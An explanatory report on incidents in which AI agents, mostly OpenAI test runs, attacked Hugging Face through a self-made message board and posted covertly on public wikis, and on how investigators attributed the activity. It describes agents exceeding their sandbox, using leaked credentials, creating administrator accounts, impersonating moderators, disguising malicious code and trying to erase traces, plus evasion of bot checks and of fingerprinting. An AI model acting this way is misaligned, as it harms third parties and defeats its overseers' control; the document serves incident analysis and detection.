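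Hugging Face had published a much more detailed account by 28 July, when Willison (2026) drew attention to it in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. According to an excerpt in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face knew who the operator was by then, but it still described a single autonomous agent "driven by a combination of OpenAI models". This is a fair description of the campaign, since the agents did work together, but it doesn't specify how many runs took part or which run did what. OpenAI had the transcripts that could show this.

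### How two investigations turned out to be one

OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving, but it did not know that they had attacked Hugging Face. On 27 June, its staff traced a port sweep, a scan for open network services, to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, heavy use by agents caused an Artifactory outage. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed a credential that many agents had shared, and resumed its tests on 7 July. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

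On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems. Staff linked the alert to ExploitGym, but nothing connected that day's activity with Hugging Face. Some of the activity came from a later run of a different model. Staff then examined a file that agents had stored publicly with a company that OpenAI identifies only as Organization 1. The file led them to a single account there, which the agents had used to store credentials and attack tools.

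On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had preserved from this account and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised it was responsible. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

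The credentials alone would not have proved that the agents carried out the attack. Agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where a stranger could have found them too. Someone else could also have used the Organization 1 account, because its login had leaked. These two matches were not independent, since anyone with access to the account could have copied the credentials stored in it. The server name is harder to explain if someone else carried out the attack, because the server was inside OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI likewise treats the credentials as making a common incident only possible, and the server name and account as further support.

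These matches identified the operator and the test, but not the specific runs. They also did not show that every OpenAI agent that had accessed Hugging Face was part of the same attack. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research workload had used six exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there, and OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion.

OpenAI could contain the agents without knowing which of them had taken part. It began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July, before it knew about the link to Hugging Face. The next day it disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and blocked the test altogether.

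### From a message to the run that wrote it

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what individual agents had done. OpenAI gave them access, and they worked at its offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their evidence was mainly a copy of the message board and a collection of transcripts.

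The copy came from one section of Artifactory with about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these had names starting with "zz", a prefix that agents used because their tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. With help from an OpenAI researcher, METR checked the other 18.8 million and found no sign of deliberate communication. Most of the "zz" entries were pieces of files rather than ordinary messages. A folder name can hold only a little text, so agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each piece separately.

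The researchers grouped pieces that shared a prefix, ordered them by index number and tried to decode the result. Over a million entries were pieces of 5,855 files, of which 4,489 decoded successfully. About 63,000 entries were individual messages. Allowing for files and messages that the sorting missed, the 1.2 million entries represented more than 70,000 messages and files.

Artifactory did not identify which agent wrote each message. As Willison notes, agents posted through an entry point that required no login. Many messages contained a name the agent had chosen for itself, but any agent could type any name. Some names were also confusing. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and a later agent with the same task chose a name that also began with PHASEONE. METR's researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some large project, and learned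 only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

On the morning of 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted response. Several agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1 per cent of the total. Each signature tied a message to a key but not to a run. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

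Transcripts provide a better way to identify a message's author. Suppose an agent posted a message asking whether anyone had a password for Hugging Face. A search for its text will find many transcripts, because messages were posted as folder names, and every agent that listed the board's contents received those names. Only the author's transcript should contain the command that created the folder. If that command matches the message, the investigator has found the run that posted it, whatever name the message contains. Once METR's researchers had a nearly complete set of transcripts, they could do this for almost any message. They concluded that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout, with occasional cases of mistaken identity.

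### A misleading set of transcripts

The researchers did not have that set on their first two visits. They worked instead with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, including mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, the vulnerabilities that the agents had used and the Modal sandbox. A search based on the known steps of an attack can miss agents that contributed in other ways, and the number of transcripts it returns does not indicate how many it missed.

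To estimate how much of the relevant activity the transcripts covered, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. METR used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and it found the authors for only three of the fifteen. A more detailed search by OpenAI found the authors for six. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack, and traced 25 per cent of these to authors in the transcripts. Allowing for authors that the search missed, the transcripts held perhaps 25 to 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

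An investigator who had only the 285 transcripts could have identified at most 285 participants. The researchers were still unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and their draft report warned that they could be missing important events. Nothing in the transcripts would have revealed the size of the gap. The researchers found it only because the board was a separate record of the same events.

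For the third visit OpenAI used a simpler rule. It collected every ExploitGym transcript from the two models, dated 7 to 13 July, that contained the board's address together with the "zz" prefix. The rule also picked up agents that had only read messages, because it did not depend on what an agent had done after finding the board. It returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier set partly overlapped with this one, and the two together gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts.

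METR then repeated the test of completeness with another 100 random messages, excluding those that were pieces of files. An AI agent searched all the transcripts for the exact point at which each message was written, and tried other methods if its first attempt failed. It found that point for 93 messages. METR believes six more came from agents in the set, or from scripts those agents had written, although the search did not find the action that posted them. In some of these cases the transcript ended before the message appeared. The search could not connect the one remaining message to any agent.

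METR concludes from this that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 leaves some room for doubt, because with one failure the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 94.5 per cent to almost 100 per cent. METR estimates that its transcripts recorded a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90 per cent, because many of them had gaps.

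The test covers only agents' posts on this board, but they also communicated through other parts of Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory. METR found this plausible but did not investigate it closely. METR's scans of the transcripts suggested that the other channels carried only a small minority of the relevant communication.

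### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave the steps of each run in order, with approximate start and end times, but no timestamps for the steps in between. OpenAI said recovering the timestamps would take too much time and computing power. Without them, the researchers could tell what each agent had done, but not the order of its actions relative to those of hundreds of others.

They estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to learn the time. An agent might run a command that prints the date, for instance, or receive a web page with a fresh timestamp. Each of these moments served as a fixed point. Between two fixed points, METR assumed that every step had taken equally long. If the fixed points are at times *t*₁ and *t*₂ and are *n* steps apart, the estimate is:

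time of step *k* = *t*₁ + (*k* / *n*) × (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Suppose an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again 40 steps later, at 10:20. The formula places the tenth step at 10:05. But if the fifth step was a command that ran for 15 minutes, the other 39 steps took five minutes in total, and the tenth step happened at about 10:16.

To measure such errors, the researchers removed a known time, estimated it from the others and compared the estimate with the known time. They did this about 139,000 times. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 90 per cent were within about a minute and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

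These figures make the estimates look somewhat more accurate than they are, because known times tend to come in clusters. A time removed from a cluster is easy to estimate from its neighbours, but a step in a long stretch without fixed points has no close neighbours. METR therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. METR's times were right to within a few seconds for the ten it had used as fixed points, and to within a few minutes for the ten it had estimated. Errors could still reach several hours near the beginning or end of a transcript, or where fixed points were sparse.

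The times are accurate enough to follow the attack from hour to hour, but often not to show which of two agents made a discovery first. Each time can be off by up to five minutes, so the times alone can order two actions only if they are more than ten minutes apart. Messages that the agents exchanged sometimes settle closer cases.

### What the investigation could attribute to particular agents

METR estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the board. Its count of about 700 participants in the attack comes from an AI model that read all the transcripts and marked those in which an agent attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly meant to help, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. An agent could therefore count as a participant without sending a command to Hugging Face's servers, and some may have joined only briefly.

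About 95 per cent of the participants ran on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. This breakdown is probably more reliable than the total, because OpenAI's records identified the model behind each transcript. METR could not rule out a small contribution from other models, but if they had posted much on the board, the researchers should have found more than one message in 100 without an identifiable author.

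OpenAI also separately lists the actions of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent confirmed that some exposed Hugging Face credentials worked, and it created a repository. Another repeated an attack that the internal model's agents had developed and ran code on a different Hugging Face server, but its attempts to reach more of the system failed. A third copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a fourth used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the intrusion to the internal model.

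For several important steps, METR's report identifies the agent and OpenAI's gives a precise time:

| Act | Agent, according to METR | Time (UTC), according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them | 38148c | 10 July, 09:41 |
| Made a Hugging Face server disclose its own files | 38148c | 11 July, 04:38 |
| First ran a command on a Hugging Face server | JAN183411 | 11 July, 16:07 |

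METR's own times for these acts are within a few minutes of OpenAI's. The agreement is reassuring, but the reports are not fully independent, because OpenAI drew on METR's investigation and METR relied on the two companies for some technical details of the attack.

The reports agree less on when the agents began to use folder names as messages. OpenAI gives 16:01 on 8 July, and METR gives about 23:00 for the first message on the main board. These times may refer to different events. In METR's account, PHASEONE10841 discovered that it could create folders about seven hours before it used one to ask for help. A folder made as an experiment and one meant for other agents to read would look much the same in a server's log, but the agent's recorded reasoning distinguishes them.

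It was harder to establish who had prompted an act than who had performed it. There is good evidence that 38148c found the credentials. METR believes that the search for them began with PHASEONE10841, which wanted access to a restricted dataset and asked the board for help on 9 July. METR thinks that MARB051, one of the agents that had become coordinators and assigned work to others, probably passed this job to 38148c. It bases this on a line in 38148c's reasoning about the need to report to "MARB", but states that it does not know for sure.

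### Gaps, unreliable analysts and OpenAI's terms

Most of the transcripts were missing some of their agent's activity. One cause was resets of the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents ran their commands. When a container reset, the agent returned to an earlier state and its transcript lost the most recent steps, but messages it had already posted stayed on the board. One agent later found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. METR estimates that resets erased 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts broke off early.

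About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained some falsified tool calls, although all those that METR found were small and obvious tests. Agents may also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. They tried to edit or delete messages, and METR saw no attempt succeed, but by the time of the copy agents had gained administrator access to the systems that ran Artifactory. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the record in any important way but cannot rule it out.

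A further weakness is that AI agents did most of the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The three investigators could not have read them in the time available, so they delegated the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and one reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. For example, one agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the agents' analysis but is not confident that it would have detected them.

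These problems affect some findings more than others. If an analysis agent reports that a run posted a particular message, a person can look up the command and compare the text. The count of 700 participants is harder to check because it depends on hundreds of judgements about what an agent was trying to do. Claims about motives are harder still. The analysis classified 97 of a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as wanting information about the scoring program, but METR did not have time to inspect these classifications in detail.

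OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier message boards, in use since May, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR's researchers could request data but could not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although METR states that the report discloses every removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

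The researchers could not run the internal model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could trace what its agents had done, but could not restart an agent from the same point with a particular message removed to see whether it would still have joined the attack.

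## What can outsiders infer from the traces agents leave on public websites?

METR could trace messages to individual runs because OpenAI gave it the transcripts. An outsider has only what a website records about its visitors, such as their posts, the names they enter, their IP addresses and the times of their visits. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026 by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, used such records to attribute about 18,000 posts to agents inside OpenAI. The company acknowledged the agents as its own the next day.

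### A message board on a dormant wiki

Most of the posts were on DSE Wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers found the posts in late August while looking for signs of other rogue agents after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the researchers asked the AI model Kimi K3 what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, then used a script to check each kind.

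The agents were answering timed web-search questions, usually in series of five. In one series, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, and about a minute for a later question. They pooled their answers on the wiki so that others could reply in time. A moderator deleted many of these pages in June, but the researchers rebuilt most of them from the edit history. A few pages are lost, partly because the wiki reliably stores only edits longer than 64 characters.

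There was little doubt that the posts came from AI agents. Seetharaman and Satter report in the Reuters story *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers recognised the agents by their superhuman speed and their focus on the kind of technical question that AI companies use in tests. The users also called themselves and one another agents. A person with a script could have faked all this, but it would have taken a lot of work to fool the few people who read the site.

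The agents' assigned task was less clear. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes it as probably a test of hacking ability, and some posts did discuss ways to attack the wiki. But the page titles were about subjects such as construction wages, which better fits a test of web research. The researchers could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing because they had none of the agents' instructions or private reasoning.

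### Was OpenAI the operator?

Attributing the agents to OpenAI required ruling out two other kinds of operator. One is an unrelated company running agents on some other model. The other is a customer running agents on OpenAI's models, which would make OpenAI the developer but not the operator. Most of the public evidence counts much more strongly against the unrelated company than against the customer.

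About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Anyone could have chosen these names, including someone trying to frame OpenAI, although a framer would normally post where people would look. A model trained partly on the output of OpenAI's models might also identify itself as one of them. These explanations seem unlikely for thousands of posts over several weeks, so the names are fairly strong evidence against an unrelated company being responsible. However, an OpenAI model working for a customer could easily choose the same names. The word "researcher" is slight evidence that OpenAI's own staff or projects were involved, but agents readily invent roles for themselves. The agents on this wiki also impersonated its moderators, in one case by using a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "e".

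Internet addresses are harder to fake than names, because a website has to send its replies to the address that contacted it. The researchers told Seetharaman and Satter that public server logs indicated that much of the activity came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies, and Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through it. The addresses are therefore some evidence that the activity didn't come from an unrelated company, but they do very little to rule out a Microsoft customer.

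The researchers also found visits to the wiki from addresses that they linked to OpenAI. The dates below come from collusion.wiki and Willison:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents first succeed in posting on DSE Wiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes some |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 21 June | First visit from an OpenAI-related address |
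| 22 June | Agents abruptly stop editing |
| 26 June | 33 OpenAI-related addresses visit |
| 1–2 July | Agents make their last edits, on a different topic |

An IP address shows which network a visitor used, but not who the visitor was or why they came. Seetharaman and Satter refer to visits by OpenAI employees, which is a reasonable inference, but the logs don't establish it. The visits still suggest that the agents may have been OpenAI's, because nobody had publicised the wiki in June and OpenAI could have learned of it from its own agents' transcripts. But the moderator could also have seen the names and complained to OpenAI, which would have led to the same visits even if the agents belonged to someone else.

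The agents stopped editing the wiki one day after the first visit, having edited it on 26 of the previous 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the researchers took this as evidence that OpenAI employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. To estimate how strong this evidence is, suppose that the activity would otherwise have ended at random on one of 40 days. The chance that it would end on the day of the first visit or the day after would be 2 in 40, or 5 per cent. If OpenAI had found its agents there, the chance that it would stop them that quickly might be 80 per cent. The likelihood ratio would be 0.80 / 0.05 = 16.

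This figure is probably too high. The researchers would presumably have found a three-day gap striking too, and allowing for that would roughly halve the ratio. The timing of the end of the activity may also not have been random. OpenAI might have noticed the surge that began on 16 June just as a large batch of tests was about to finish. The moderator's deletions could have driven the agents elsewhere, and the edits in July could mean that OpenAI's shutdown was incomplete or that a new batch had started. Most of the visits came after the agents had stopped, so those visits cannot help explain the timing.

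Even if OpenAI did stop the agents, it might have done so by cutting off a customer. Thirty-three addresses in one day would be a lot of attention for OpenAI to give a customer's agents, though one person can use several addresses. This is some of the better evidence that OpenAI was the operator, but it is far from conclusive.

### Correlated evidence

It would be a mistake to multiply the likelihood ratios for all these items, because the items are not independent. For two pieces of evidence, the correct calculation is:

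combined ratio = ratio for the names × ratio for Azure *among agents with such names*

Suppose names of this kind are 20 times more probable if OpenAI is the operator than if someone else is. Suppose also that OpenAI's agents use Azure 80 per cent of the time and other operators' agents use it 20 per cent of the time, a ratio of 4. Multiplying the two ratios gives 80, which is too high because other operators whose agents call themselves OpenAI's are often customers who use OpenAI's models, and these customers are more likely than most operators to use Azure. If other operators' agents with such names use Azure 40 per cent of the time, the second ratio is only 2 and the combined ratio is 40. These figures are invented, but the real combined ratio would also be lower than simple multiplication suggests.

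The mistake is even worse if an investigator counts every edit separately. If each edit has a ratio of 4, ten edits from Azure would favour OpenAI by more than a million to one. But a single operator who rents machines on Azure could produce thousands of edits, so later edits add almost nothing to the first few. The visits may also depend on the names, if the names led someone to alert OpenAI.

News reports can create a similar illusion, since most of them repeat collusion.wiki's findings. But two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. Anonymous sources are hard for readers to assess, but if these two knew of the incident from their work, their accounts did not depend on the wiki's names or addresses.

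*How good are slop-vestigators?* tested AI models as investigators, and its results give some idea of how clearly the wiki's records point to OpenAI. The testers gave twelve models the records and asked them to work out what had happened. They scored the models' reports mainly on how many of 38 findings from the human investigation they included, and the best model averaged about 51 per cent. In a second version, the testers replaced "OpenAI" and "GPT" with "Anthropic" and "Claude" throughout, and the Azure addresses with ones from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. In both versions, OpenAI's models were much less likely than other models to attribute the agents to an AI company. The testers found no statistically significant sign that models protected their own developer in particular.

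A commenter who appears to be one of the testers adds that the records do not clearly point to an OpenAI leak if the reader knows nothing about the Hugging Face attack. By September, readers knew that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had used an improvised message board during a test, so they had good reason to suspect the company before looking at any addresses. The scores measure agreement with the human investigators, who might have been wrong.

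### What OpenAI confirmed and denied

Before the findings came out, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. The spokesperson also said the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face, which suggests that OpenAI already knew something about the activity. On 5 September the company posted a statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. In it, OpenAI refers to the "wiki incident," in which "our agents wrote to several internet sites".

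OpenAI's statement is much stronger evidence than anything in the wiki's records, because OpenAI can check its own transcripts and had no obvious reason to accept blame for someone else's agents. According to Nolan, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* describes the agents as "apparently linked to OpenAI", which fits the evidence available on 4 September but is more cautious than necessary after the statement.

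The statement does not identify the model, the number of agents or the other sites, and it does not say when OpenAI learned of the activity or whether it stopped the agents on 22 June. The researchers' explanation of why the agents stopped is therefore still an inference, though it is more plausible now that OpenAI has accepted that the agents were its own. OpenAI called the incident a case of misalignment similar to others it had already disclosed. It denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and it disputed a security researcher's claim that the agents' tampering with the wiki was attempted hacking.

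### Why 3,700 names do not mean 3,700 agents

Ars Technica reports that the posts carried 3,700 distinct names over six weeks, or about five posts per name. The number of names is not necessarily the number of agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) states that the original Reuters story documented thousands of agents, but the figure in that story is a number of edits.

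The number of names on a wiki is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of runs that used it. Suppose three runs use the wiki. The first signs its posts "OpenAIResearcher", then starts a new question and signs as "OAIResearchMar26". The second and third run on the same model with similar instructions, and both choose "OpenAIResearcher" because it is an obvious name. The wiki then shows two names for three runs. If the first run had instead changed its name for every question, the wiki might show six. A fourth run that only read the answers would not appear among the authors.

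METR found that each name on the Hugging Face attackers' message board usually belonged to one agent throughout, but it could check the names against transcripts. On the wiki, an investigator would have to rely on clues in the posts. If two different countdowns are posted under one name at the same moment, two runs are probably using that name. Some agents also set up "heartbeats", regular signals meant to reveal when an agent had been terminated, so if the signals stop, the run might have ended. Showing that two names belong to the same run is harder, because agents copied one another's answers and methods. Addresses are little help, since many runs can share one address and a single run can use several.

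### Linking one site to another

Axios reports that within hours of the report, volunteers began finding other sites the agents had used. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) puts the number at more than ten, based on six independent investigations and data Reuters reviewed. Fortune (2026) reports nearly 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites from agents working together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

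A shared question is good evidence that two groups of posts are connected, because unrelated operators would seldom give their agents the same obscure question in the same weeks unless it came from a public test. The dates also make imitation unlikely, since the chemistry edits came before anyone had published the names and habits of the agents on the German wiki. The dates don't help with posts after 4 September, when anyone could have copied those details. The six investigations are less independent than they seem if they all searched for the signs that collusion.wiki had described.

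Agents also left traces in web traffic. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested one campus news page tens of thousands of times. According to Fortune, the requests left the agents' queries about FBI crime data in the log, along with one user's access key. Such a key may lead to an account holder, who might not be the agents' operator. Fortune quotes a comment that almost anyone could obtain these keys and that some people guarded theirs badly.

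Similar habits are weaker evidence that agents belong to the same group, because two groups running on similar models could easily think of the same trick separately. Agents on the German wiki gave a backup page a name beginning with "ZZZ" so that it would survive a moderator who was deleting pages in alphabetical order. Agents on OpenAI's Artifactory server began their messages with "zz" so that the messages would appear at the top of a reversed list. collusion.wiki describes the two groups as probably distinct, and OpenAI also said the incidents were unrelated.

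A site's owner can often see more than the public can. According to *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported on 5 October that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. The foundation discovered this activity itself. An owner's private logs can help connect requests that leave no public text, but they record only what the agents sent to that site.

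All these searches are best at finding agents that wrote something conspicuous on a site with a public history. Agents that used neutral names, or wrote on sites that delete old posts, would be much harder to find. The known sites are therefore a poor basis for estimating total activity or OpenAI's share of it.

### When the model or operator stays unknown

The nonprofit research group Transluce has published a series of cases that ended with different degrees of certainty. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists five from September and October 2026, three of which show how much depends on the kind of record available:

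| Activity | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Attempts to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and get past bot checks during public benchmark runs | MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5 |
| Use of public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner | Model and operator unknown |
| Searches of five historical newspaper archives through the service urlquery | Model and operator unknown |

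The difference is probably the link to an identified benchmark run. People who run public benchmarks normally record which model they are testing, so an investigator who can match an action to a run can look up the model's name. This is much more direct than guessing from addresses or a model's writing style. However, it depends on the record being correct, and it identifies the model rather than the person or company that ran it. Transluce names the models in this case but does not name an operator in its summary, and it did not establish that any attempt to get past the checks succeeded.

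In the Garner case, investigators could identify the task but not the agent. One of the two workflows had spread its code across 42 web addresses, and the recording belonged to a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. Many companies and researchers run this test on many models, so the question does little to identify the agent or its operator. A question from a private test would reveal much more about the operator, because few people would have it.

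Outsiders can infer even less from the newspaper searches, which Transluce presents only as a possible new task for agents. Urlquery is a public service that examines web pages on a user's behalf, so a request made through it reaches an archive from the service's address instead of the agent's. The service's private records might identify the account or address behind the request. An investigator would probably still need a transcript from the operator or a matching call in the vendor's logs to name the model.

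## Can an agent be recognised by how it writes and behaves?

An investigator who can get neither the operator's transcripts nor the vendor's logs can still study what an agent wrote and how it behaved. A fingerprint is a pattern in text, timing or tool use that distinguishes one model or agent from others. Passive fingerprints are side effects of a model's training or a harness's design, while active marks are patterns an operator adds on purpose. In experiments, passive fingerprints have identified models and harnesses well when the right one was among the candidates. They are much less useful for distinguishing two runs of the same model.

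### Word choice and formatting

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. The classifier named the right model for 97.1 per cent of the test answers, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

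To find out what the classifier relied on, they altered all the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set:

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, no punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bold type | 73.1% |
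| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Much of what identifies a model is its word choice, since identification stays accurate when the words are out of order. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly" and "overall", for instance, and Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". But the models must also differ in what they mention, because most of the accuracy remains after translation into Chinese, which removes the English words.

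The results for paraphrases and translations are somewhat better than an investigator could expect, because the researchers knew how they had altered the text and could train a classifier on other text altered the same way. An investigator who doesn't know that someone has rewritten a message would probably use a classifier trained on ordinary text.

New prompts were less of a problem for classifiers. In a test with four smaller models, classifiers trained on answers to one collection of prompts scored between 88 and 99 per cent on answers to three other collections.

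Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, can nearly erase the differences between models. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Fine-tuning can also create differences between copies of the same model. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time. An operator who fine-tunes an open model may therefore give it another model's style without intending to mislead anyone.

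A classifier of this kind also has to choose from the models in its training data. When the researchers left Grok out of that data, the classifier attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Newer models have not solved this problem. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether five frontier models could name the source of a text without a list of candidates. The three best at the task attributed almost every text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. The researchers consider this consistent with public reports of distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of another company's model.

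### Clicks, keystrokes and pauses

An agent that browses the web may write very little, but the sites it visits can record its actions. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models each carry out 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon through the same harness. A script in each page recorded and timed every click, scroll and keypress. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a classifier identifies most of a model's sessions and rarely attributes other models' sessions to it.

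The best score for any single model was 0.96, on one of four sets of tasks. The average over all models and tasks was 0.75, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Scores were much lower for short visits, averaging 0.27 after ten recorded events but 0.72 after a hundred.

The most useful clues were about timing, such as how long an agent waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied, so random delays between actions made the classifier much worse. After the researchers retrained it on sessions with delays, it largely recovered by relying more on where agents clicked and which keys they pressed. They also told every model to follow the same browsing procedure. On one set of shopping tasks, this cut the classifier's score from 0.917 to 0.443, and retraining raised it to 0.955. An investigator can therefore identify models despite a simple disguise, but only with sample sessions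 in which known models use the same disguise.

Changing the harness lowered performance more. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on sessions from another, although training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Models missing from the training data were also hard to recognise as unfamiliar. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was included in training, but when it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging it as unknown on three of the four sets.

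Other experiments identify whole products, each a combination of harness and model. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) ran seven browsing agents about 1,000 times each on a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. Its classifier scored above 0.99 using only typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Many of the habits it relied on come from the software around the model. Skyvern, an open-source agent, fills in all but the last 20 characters of a long entry at once, then types the rest. ChatGPT Agent pastes text with the Windows keyboard shortcut even when its browser claims to run on a Mac.

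The score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a kind of task missing from the training data. Adding browser details such as screen size and fonts raised it to at least 0.93. These details are less specific to an agent than that score suggests, because they often describe the computer it runs on. Three of the agents had identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran six web agents 30 times each and compared four kinds of evidence that a website can collect:

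| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Behaviour on the page | 100% |
| Timing of requests | 85.7% |
| Headers that the browser sends with each request | 82.0% |
| Handshake that sets up encryption | 76.7% |

Three of the six agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the classifier still separated them perfectly by behaviour, so the harness alone can make an agent recognisable. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked almost the same at the network level, and the classifier never identified Google's correctly from the headers or the handshake. The perfect score for behaviour comes from a single website with fixed instructions and is unlikely to be repeated on an ordinary site. The test also did not include later versions of the agents.

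### Encrypted traffic and coding habits

An internet provider, or anyone else watching the connection between a user and an agent, normally cannot read the messages but can see the size and timing of each packet. Generating an image, for example, causes a pause and then a large burst of data, while plain conversation produces a steadier flow. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used these patterns to identify 50 agents built for particular jobs, with an F1 score of 0.866. The median score stayed above 0.80 when the traffic also included agents the classifier had never seen. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the underlying model was identified from traffic with 97.7 per cent accuracy.

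Investigators can identify an agent from its traffic more easily than they can tell whether it did anything wrong. *ANT* (2026) tested 13 methods of traffic analysis on recorded agent sessions and found that they often missed malicious tasks that resembled ordinary work. An investigator might therefore learn which agent was active at 02:14 without learning whether it deleted anything.

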